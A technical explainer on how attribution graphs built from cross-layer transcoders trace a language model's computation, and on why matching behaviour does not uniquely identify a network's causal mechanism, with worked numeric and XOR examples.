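# When attribution graphs over learned features identify the true causal mechanism

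## What an attribution graph claims and what identifying a mechanism means

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a neural network arrived at a particular output. Its nodes represent pieces of the input, internal features active at the time, and candidate outputs. Each weighted arrow gives the direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the current form of the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* and used it on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation.

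The features in an attribution graph belong to a second network, which researchers train to imitate parts of the network under study. A graph that describes this second network perfectly can therefore still describe the original badly. Whether the graph captures the original's mechanism is a causal question, and the statistics of causal inference has well-developed terms for stating it.

### From neurons to features

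Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every component takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position draws on the others, and uses it to copy over a linear transformation of the information at those positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They project the vector into a wider space, apply a simple nonlinear function to each number there to get the activation of one neuron, and project the activations back. Normalisation steps rescale the vector along the way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),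 explains that because components only add to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Tracing is possible because a contribution from layer 3 is still a term in that sum at layer 20.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes them hard to use as the nodes of a graph, though they would otherwise be the natural choice. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and these directions overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

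A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector h from one place in the network, encodes it as a much longer vector z of feature activations, most of them zero, and decodes z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the decoder and λ sets how strongly feature activity is penalised. Each feature has an encoder direction that it reads from and a decoder direction that it writes to. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

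An SAE describes a vector at one point but doesn't show how an MLP layer turned one vector into another. A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs as reconstructing activations and transcoders as imitating what the MLP does to them. Transcoder features can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, and an analyst can trace an effect through the layer despite its nonlinearity. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), features write only to the layer they replace.

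In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reconstruction of a layer's MLP output is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token.

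### What the graph is a graph of

Replacing a network's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model. With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, the replacement model's top next token agreed with the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with under 80% confidence, so this figure leaves out the easy ones. This match is too loose to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and they add error nodes, which carry whatever part of each layer's output the transcoder failed to reproduce. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

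An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Each edge's weight is the source's activation times the strength of its linear connection to the target. The local replacement model matches the original model by construction on the prompt it was built for, so the match is no evidence about the original model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues make this point and compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

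One of their examples is a prompt that introduces a fictional body, the National Digital Analytics Group, and ends with "(N", the start of its acronym. The model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group connect to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. These feed into a "say DAG" feature, which feeds into the output. The word National has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

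### Association, intervention, counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* traces the idea to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, endogenous variables take theirs from the equations, and an arrow runs from X to Y if Y depends on X. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with a constant, leaving every other equation unchanged, and recomputing. A neural network fits this form, with the input tokens as exogenous variables, the activations as endogenous variables, and the weights supplying the equations.

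Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. On the lowest rung, association, a researcher finds that activations at some layer predict refusal. This shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. On the second rung, intervention, the researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes over a set of prompts. This shows that the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions, but other routes to refusal may exist. On the top rung, a counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change inside the model would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded.

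Answering a counterfactual question requires more than the ability to intervene. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations it has for the Colosseum. The standard method is to infer the background conditions from the observed run, make the change, and compute forward with those conditions held fixed. They argue that activation patching, which overwrites an activation with its value from another run, performs only the second step, and that counterfactual claims about language models are mostly unverifiable.

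This seems too pessimistic for raw activations. A forward pass is deterministic until the final sampling of a token, the prompt is the only background condition, and rerunning the network from layer 5 with the swapped numbers gives the answer. The difficulty returns when the variable is "the landmark's location" rather than a list of numbers, because someone then has to decide which numbers make up the location and what to hold fixed while changing it.

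Researchers often make stronger claims than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read this way, or 47% after discounting conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough, because the language models that annotated the claims showed only middling agreement and the papers were not a formal sample, but the habit is clearly common.

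### Identifiability

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand, meaning the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. The next step is to determine whether that quantity is identifiable, meaning that the evidence and stated assumptions fix it uniquely, up to a stated set of harmless differences. Explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class.

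Two programs can both add three numbers a, b and c but use different intermediate steps. The first computes m = a + b and then outputs m + c; the second computes m = b + c and then outputs a + m. Their outputs match on every input, so they are in the same equivalence class under input-output data. Such data can identify the sum but not the intermediate step. An experimenter who can also set m directly can tell the programs apart. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, both normally output 6, but if m is set to 10, the first outputs 13 and the second outputs 11.

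Interpretability papers often rely on assumptions they don't state. *Position* (2026), a separate paper with the same short title, lists several behind activation patching, including that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that patching does not activate parallel circuits that were dormant in the normal run.

### What is known and what is not

In most sciences the causal graph is hidden and the data are noisy, but anyone with access to a neural network can read and change every weight and activation, and so can calculate whether one neuron affects another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model. They contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables with perfect precision.

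The complete low-level graph explains nothing to a human reader, so researchers want a smaller model over higher-level variables that is still true of the network. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction defines when one causal model is an accurate simplification of another. Roughly, each high-level variable must correspond to a group of low-level ones, and intervening at the high level must give the same result as making the corresponding change at the low level. The theory may not be enough to determine which interpretations are valid, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls for further frameworks alongside it. But it correctly places the uncertainty in the step from the known network to the chosen higher-level description.

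Anyone who presents an attribution graph as the network's mechanism makes three claims about that step.

- The variables are the right ones. In the acronym example, "say DAG" has to be a unit in the model's own computation, and not just one convenient way among several of carving up its activations.
- The connections are right. An arrow from a letter feature to "say DAG" means that the first acts on the second without passing through some other step, and the lack of an arrow means that there is no such effect.
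- The functions are right. Each feature has to respond to its inputs as the graph implies, by adding up weighted contributions and firing above a threshold.

A graph's variables, arrows and functions can fail separately. If the researchers' guess about the word National is correct, its feature may be a good variable whose real influence is missing from the arrows. A graph can also have the right variables and arrows but the wrong function. Suppose a target computes the product uv, while the graph implies u + v − 1. At u = v = 1 the two expressions have the same value and the same slopes, so an analysis of that one prompt cannot distinguish them. At u = v = 2, however, uv is 4 and u + v − 1 is 3.

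### Harmless and harmful differences

Differences in how two graphs number or scale their features do not matter. If we multiply a feature's encoder direction and threshold by a positive number k and divide its decoder direction by k, its activation grows by a factor of k and its effect per unit of activation shrinks by the same factor, so every outgoing edge keeps its weight. The incoming edges and the threshold all grow by a factor of k, so their relative sizes stay the same. (A negative k would make the feature fire on different inputs.) SAE training usually removes this freedom by holding decoder directions at length one. Barez and colleagues explain that without this constraint, the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions, with no gain in sparsity.

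Mixing is a real difference, but Joshi and colleagues point out that reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish a dictionary with one feature for speech and one for music from a dictionary whose features each blend the two. A different intermediate step is also a real difference, as with the two adding programs, even if the outputs are always the same. How much these differences matter depends on the use. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require only the correct subspace for a group of related concepts, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. An attribution graph labels each node, or each small group of nodes, separately and draws arrows between them, so it needs something close to the stricter standard.

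### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

The literature uses one word, faithfulness, for three different things. (It has a further use, which *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reviews, for whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer. That is a separate subject.)

In causal inference, faithfulness is the assumption that the world contains no causal paths whose effects cancel out. A clearer name would be the "no-cancellation condition." If A raises B by 2 directly but lowers it by 2 through C, A and B look unrelated, and an analyst who relies on that appearance will miss the real causal links.

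Circuit researchers usually use "faithfulness" to mean a score. They pick out a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's components, replace the activity of everything outside it, and measure how much of the original behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues note that some researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. "Behavioural match" is a more accurate name for the score, and a high score can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of automatically discovered circuits of equal size. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better result on one such score did worse on held-out data.

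The most important property for attribution graphs is mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the substitute model computes its output by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing the effects. Agreement is good evidence of shared steps, but it covers only the perturbations tested.

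## How backward tracing builds the graph

Building an attribution graph requires transcoders, which are trained once per model. Training them takes much more compute than tracing a prompt. To trace a prompt, an analyst runs it through the original network, records the activations, and works backwards from the output to find which earlier nodes supplied the input to each active feature. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda introduced this backward procedure for per-layer transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Ameisen and colleagues extended it to cross-layer transcoders, added error nodes and changed the pruning method.

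### Training the transcoders

From an MLP layer's input x, a PLT computes the feature activations z = f(Ex + b), where the function f sets most entries to zero. It then predicts the layer's output y as ŷ = Dz + b′. The loss that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe has the same form as an SAE's, except that the target is y:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A CLT has to learn all layers together, so its reconstruction loss is the sum of ‖y − ŷ‖² over all layers. To this Ameisen and colleagues add a sparsity loss, summed over every feature i at every layer:

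λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, and λ and c are settings researchers choose. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, each strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The penalty λ‖z‖₁, by contrast, keeps growing with the activation, which pushes activations below the values that would reconstruct best. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖ serves the same purpose as holding decoder directions at length one in an SAE.

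Both terms depend only on the MLP layers' inputs and outputs and on the transcoder's own activity, not on how the original layer computes y from x.

The sparsity method strongly affects which features a CLT learns. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four CLTs of equal size on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. One used JumpReLU, the activation function of Ameisen and colleagues, which passes a value through unchanged above a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. Its sparsity penalty was meant to bring the number of active features per token to 360, but training stalled at 452. By the end, 41.2% of its features were dead, meaning they had stopped firing, and 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained. Their proposed method drops the penalty and keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all layers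 combined. It left 27.1% of the variance unexplained and 3.2% of the features dead. It also spread the active features unevenly, with about 14 per token at layer 16 and fewer than one at layer 36. Tracing the same prompt through these two CLTs would start from different sets of active features.

Larger models are harder to reconstruct. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the error was still 21.7%.

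### Swapping them in and fixing the rest

The encoders train only on activations from the original network, but in the replacement model they receive activations that earlier reconstructions have altered, so errors build up from layer to layer.

The local replacement model avoids this by holding attention patterns and normalisation constant and adding error terms, but it covers only one prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, gives the details. Normalisation subtracts a mean and then divides by a measure of spread. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so only the divisor has to be held constant. The error term for each MLP layer is a constant vector, r = y − ŷ, where y is the layer's actual output and ŷ is the replacement's estimate of it.

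Together these changes remove every nonlinearity except the features' activation functions. They also prevent the graph from showing why a head attended where it did or what computation an error vector contains.

### Sending a gradient back from each target

Tracing starts at the output. Hanna and Ameisen give Qwen-3 14B, another open model, the text "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continues with "an", the article that fits "accountant". They trace back from the logit for "an", the raw score the model gives this token before turning scores into probabilities. The final layer computes this logit as a dot product between the residual stream and a vector for "an". They subtract the average vector over the vocabulary from the vector for "an", so that the graph shows what favours "an" over a typical token.

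Backward tracing inserts this vector as a gradient at the end of the network and runs a backward pass. The gradient flows through the residual connections and the fixed attention heads but stops at every MLP output. At each earlier point, it gives how much a small addition to the residual stream in any direction would change the target. A source node's direct effect on the target is the dot product of this gradient with the vector the node wrote to the stream at that point.

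For a feature as target, the procedure is the same, except that the starting vector is the feature's encoder direction and the quantity to explain is its pre-activation, the number that goes into its activation function. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a · dᵀJe

where a is the source's activation, d its decoder direction, e the target's encoder direction, and J the fixed linear map from the place where the source writes to the place where the target reads. J is a sum over all routes between the two places. On each route, every step either passes the vector along the residual stream unchanged or sends it through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. An edge from an error node is rᵀJe, and an edge from a token is the same expression with the token's embedding in place of r. Error nodes and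 tokens have no incoming edges.

For a cross-layer feature, the edge weight is *a* × Σ dᵀJe, where the sum runs over layers from the feature's own to the one just before the target's. A single edge can therefore combine the feature's writes at a dozen layers.

Because the gradient stops at MLP outputs, an edge leaves out effects that pass through other features, which appear instead as paths of several edges. One backward pass finds all the edges into one target, and the analyst repeats it for each active feature. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), starts by default from at most ten candidate outputs, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and keeps at most 7,500 features. Hanna and Ameisen used it to build graphs in between a few seconds and two minutes each.

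When two features are at the same position, the part of the edge that runs straight along the residual stream is the activation times dᵀe. The weight dᵀe is the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of these fixed weights are interference. Millions of features share one stream, so nearly every pair has some overlap, including pairs that never fire together. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Multiplying by the activations on a real prompt removes such connections, which is one reason the method describes one prompt at a time instead of reading the connections off the weights once for all prompts.

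### A worked example

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions, and a source and target at the same token position with no attention between them, so that J changes nothing. The source feature has activation 2 and decoder direction (1, 0.5). The target's encoder direction is (0.6, −0.4). The edge is

2 × (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4)) = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8

The transcoder missed part of the MLP output at the source's layer, leaving an error vector of (0.3, 0.1). This error's edge to the target is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14. The target also has a bias of −0.2. If nothing else writes to the stream, the target's pre-activation is 0.8 + 0.14 − 0.2 = 0.74.

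If the source were at an earlier token, its influence would have to travel through an attention head. A head that attended to it with weight 0.5 and copied the vector unchanged would reduce the edge to 0.4. The graph would show this smaller edge but not what set the attention weight to 0.5.

The bias has no node in the graph. *DifFRACT* combines all such constants into one number per target and shows that the pre-activation minus this number equals the sum of the incoming edges. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have no biases, so the incoming edges sum to the full pre-activation.

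### Why the sum is exact, and why that is weak evidence

The decomposition is exact. Once the attention patterns and normalisation divisors are constants, the target's pre-activation is a linear function of the token embeddings and the earlier MLP outputs, plus a constant. Each MLP output equals the sum of its features' contributions plus r, because r is defined as the output minus those contributions. Substituting this expression for each MLP output and multiplying out gives one term per node, and those terms are the edges.

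This argument doesn't depend on the transcoder being trained. It works with any set of features, because the error vector contains whatever they fail to reconstruct. In the example, the original MLP layer wrote 2 × (1, 0.5) + (0.3, 0.1) = (2.3, 1.1). Suppose a useless dictionary describes this output with one feature of activation 5 and decoder direction (0, 1). The error vector is then (2.3, −3.9). The feature's edge to the target is −2, the error's edge is 2.94, and with the bias the total is again 0.74. Both graphs are exact, but the new one shows a strong inhibiting feature where the old one showed an exciting feature.

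A small error term does not prove that a graph identifies the true mechanism either. Two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and activations 2.3 and 1.1 reproduce the output with no error, and their edges are 1.38 and −0.44. This graph has one feature that raises the target and another that lowers it, while the original graph has a single feature that raises it and a small error. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which description, if either, matches a division that the network itself makes.

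The local replacement model is also guaranteed to match the original model only on the prompt it was built for. Suppose a different prompt raises the first source feature's activation from 2 to 3, and the original layer writes (3.1, 2.0). The local replacement model built for the old prompt keeps that prompt's error vector, so it computes 3 × (1, 0.5) + (0.3, 0.1) = (3.3, 1.6) and gives the target a pre-activation of 1.14. Applying the target's encoder to the original model's activations gives 0.86. The analyst can restore the match by computing a new error vector for the new prompt, but this produces a different local replacement model.

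### Indirect influence

Most features affect the output through other features, so direct edges alone are a poor guide to a node's importance. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sum its influence over all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix Â, whose rows are targets and whose columns are sources, the indirect influence is

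B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of Â are the strengths of single edges, those of Â² are the total strengths of two-edge paths, and so on. A path's strength is the product of its shares. Edges only run forward through the network, so the series ends after finitely many terms. If the graph has several candidate outputs, a node's importance is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

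Continuing the example, suppose the source feature receives all its input from one token, the target feature has an edge of 1.5 to the output, and the source has a direct edge of −0.5 to the output. The output's incoming shares are then 0.75 from the target and 0.25 from the source. The target's are 0.851 from the source (0.8 out of 0.94) and 0.149 from the error node. The source's influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.851 = 0.888.

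| Node | Influence on the output | Share of its input from tokens and features |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 (by convention) | 1 |
| Target feature | 0.750 | 0.851 |
| Source feature | 0.888 | 1 |
| Token | 0.888 | no inputs |
| Error node | 0.112 | no inputs |

The source excites the output through the target and inhibits it directly, but taking absolute values adds the sizes of these two effects instead of letting them offset each other. Influence computed this way measures the total strength of the paths through a node, which can differ greatly from how much the output would change if the node were removed.

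### Pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then recompute the influences in the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target node's input by that node's influence. They keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

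The 80% threshold corresponds only loosely to the share of the behaviour explained. In the example, the influences of the four nodes below the output add up to 2.64, because a path through three nodes is counted once at each node. The source, token and target nodes together account for more than 80% of that total, so pruning removes the error node.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. On a prompt asking for the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group", a 95% node threshold left 236 nodes, the default 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Pruning by this measure can remove nodes that matter causally, such as backup routes that contribute little on the prompt.

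Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The published diagrams are smaller because the researchers group similar features into "supernodes" by hand. In the acronym graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D matters there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

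### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from its features and how much from its errors. Both range from 0 to 1.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens and passes only through features. Every path begins at a token or an error node, so the score equals the total influence of the tokens, which is 0.888 in the example. A single error node on an important route can lower the score a lot.

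The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features, averaged over all nodes with inputs and weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the example this is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.851 + 0.888 × 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.888), or about 0.96. For pruned graphs, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. In the security group example, completeness was 0.87 at the 95% threshold, 0.70 at the default and 0.58 at 70%.

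The replacement score differs much more between the two kinds of transcoder than the completeness score does. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the PLT graph had 0.78 and 0.37. PLT graphs tend to have longer chains of features, so errors can enter at more points.

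On Qwen3-8B-Base, the four CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues had replacement scores of 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness scores of 0.889 to 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction of the four but came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Comparing these figures is risky because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ.

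More importantly, neither score measures whether the features are the right ones. The dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no error in the worked example, so a graph built on it would score 1 on both. The same can happen in real networks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) observes that a graph using all of the original network's neurons would have a replacement score of 1. The scores are useful for finding prompts on which a dictionary fails, because a low score means much of the computation is hidden in error nodes.

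### How often the outputs match

A harder test removes the error terms, lets the replacement model compute its own attention patterns, and checks whether it still predicts the same next token as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' figure of 50% comes from this test. The match rate rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs with the same total number of features.

Some 2026 agreement rates for open models are far higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used PLTs on four Qwen-3 models to study how AI agents store and retrieve facts about a user. Their replacement models matched the original's top token on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%) for the 0.6-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, and on 146 of 150 (97.3%) for the 4-billion and 8-billion ones.

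The two tests differ too much for these numbers to show that transcoders went from 50% to nearly perfect within a year. Mao and colleagues took each prompt from one of three narrow tasks and ended it with the opening of a fixed data format. In one task, the only valid continuations were four command words. Ameisen and colleagues drew their prompts from varied text and left out those that the model found easy. Mao and colleagues also don't specify in their description of the test whether they kept the error terms. If they did, a near-perfect match would be unsurprising.

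The choice of test tokens alone can greatly change how often a replacement model matches the original model's top prediction. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse adapters to capture how a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, differs from its base model. Across 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's own text, the base model with adapters matched the reasoning model's top prediction 86.4% to 90.8% of the time, depending on sparsity. But the base model alone matched it 60.8% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict. The adapters also had an easier task than a full set of transcoders, which must reproduce the MLP layers from scratch.

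Replacing more of the network can also reduce its accuracy. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced the MLPs in its last few layers, but became less accurate when they replaced the MLPs in all layers at all positions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test transcoders as substitutes for a network's MLPs. Each transcoder can read the original network's activations, it can read activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders, or researchers can replace one layer at a time. If the transcoders reproduced each MLP's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results. A large gap between the results, which a single match rate would not show, suggests that the transcoders work only on the inputs they were trained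 for or that later layers compensate for earlier errors.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a good output match either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a different kind of replacement model for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and adding a trained linear correction. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. The same pattern held on other models. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. If so, a transcoder can learn a feature that reduces the error nodes in a graph but represents something the network's output hardly depends on.

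## Why matching behaviour does not single out one mechanism

Even if a replacement model reproduced every output of the original, it could compute them differently. The two adding programs were an invented example of this. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how often matching behaviour leaves the mechanism open in trained networks. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one. They define an explanation as an algorithm plus a statement of where in the network each step takes place.

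Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, the function of two binary inputs A and B that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. The OR/AND algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. The one-sided algorithm computes "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 when either is true. Identifying the network's mechanism therefore means finding which gates it computes and in which neurons.

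### Finding a circuit, then interpreting it

One common strategy is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Analysts who use attribution graphs do this too, pruning the graph and then interpreting the features that remain. Méloux and colleagues applied the strategy to every possible circuit in the XOR network, deleting everything outside each circuit and running what was left as a network of its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error.

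They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they tried the possible ways of splitting its activations into a low group (0) and a high group (1), and noted which logic gate each split produced. They counted an interpretation as valid if every neuron in the circuit had a gate consistent with the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

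Many of these are not serious rivals. For a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some of them differ only in the gate at the output. Call the two neurons just before the output p and q. Two of the interpretations agree on the gate for p and the gate for q, and over the four possible inputs (p, q) takes the values (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but never (0, 0). In one interpretation the output is "not p", and in the other it is "q and not p". These gates disagree only at (0, 0), so an experimenter could distinguish them by forcing both neurons to 0, which should give an output of 1 under "not p" and 0 under "q and not p". The search did not include such interventions, which is one reason the count is so high.

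### Proposing an algorithm, then locating it

The opposite strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that play the roles of its variables. This one does use interventions. It relies on the standard test in causal abstraction, the interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to the algorithm and the network in parallel. For one variable of the algorithm, it works as follows:

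1. Run the algorithm and the network on a source input. Record the variable's value and the activations of the neurons assigned to it.
2. Run both on a different input, the base. On reaching the variable and its neurons, overwrite them with the recorded source values, and let both computations continue.
3. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the outputs agree.

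Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, u = "A or B" and v = "A and B", and outputs 1 if u − v is above 0.5. We first test the OR/AND algorithm, with u and v as its two variables. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we replace the base value of v with its source value. The algorithm now has "A or B" = 1 from the base and "A and B" = 1 from the source, so it outputs 0. The network computes u − v = 1 − 1 = 0 and also outputs 0. The two agree on every other pair, so the IIA is 1.

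Suppose we instead align u with "A without B" and v with "B without A", the variables of the one-sided algorithm. We can test this alignment by taking (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and swapping u. In the algorithm, "A without B" is 0 for both inputs and "B without A" is still 1, so the output stays 1. In the network, the swap changes u from 1 to 0, and the output is 0. The test rejects this alignment even though both algorithms compute XOR perfectly, so interchange interventions can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour.

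They still didn't produce a unique answer. In the first XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect IIA, some for each algorithm. In the second, they tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth, and four had placements with perfect IIA. The table compares these two networks with the average for all networks in the basic set-up, which also includes simpler gates.

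| | First XOR network | Second XOR network | Average network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 | 52.3 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 | 107,000 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA | 2 (of 2 tested) | 4 (of 56 tested) | 2.70 |
| Perfect placements of those algorithms | 159 | 12 | 9.86 |

Interventions on the second network reduced 56 candidates to nearly a single algorithm, so the result is less damaging than it looks. The network's four formulas form two pairs, and within each pair the same neurons hold the same variables with 0 and 1 swapped, which is a harmless difference of labelling. Merging the pairs leaves two algorithms and six placements. One is the OR/AND algorithm. The other computes XOR in the same way and then combines the result with "A or B" again, which doesn't change the output. The interventions did not determine the algorithm's location,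 because either of two first-layer neurons can serve as "A or B" with perfect IIA.

### What changes the counts

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are undercounts because the larger searches covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

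Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on up to six logic gates at once, and the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to about four. A network with less spare capacity presumably has fewer redundant ways to do each task.

Changes to training did not single out one explanation. Noisy training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The noise had no significant effect on algorithm placements. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

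In a larger test, the team trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, so they isolated its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

It is unclear what this implies for language models. They are much larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform very many tasks with the same neurons, which should reduce it. In these experiments, neither simplicity, a natural criterion for choosing among explanations, nor sparsity narrowed them to one.

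### Alignment maps that can fit anything

In the XOR networks, particular neurons encoded each variable. Language models usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates, convert back, and run the rest of the network. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses a linear map much like a rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the candidate algorithm predicts.

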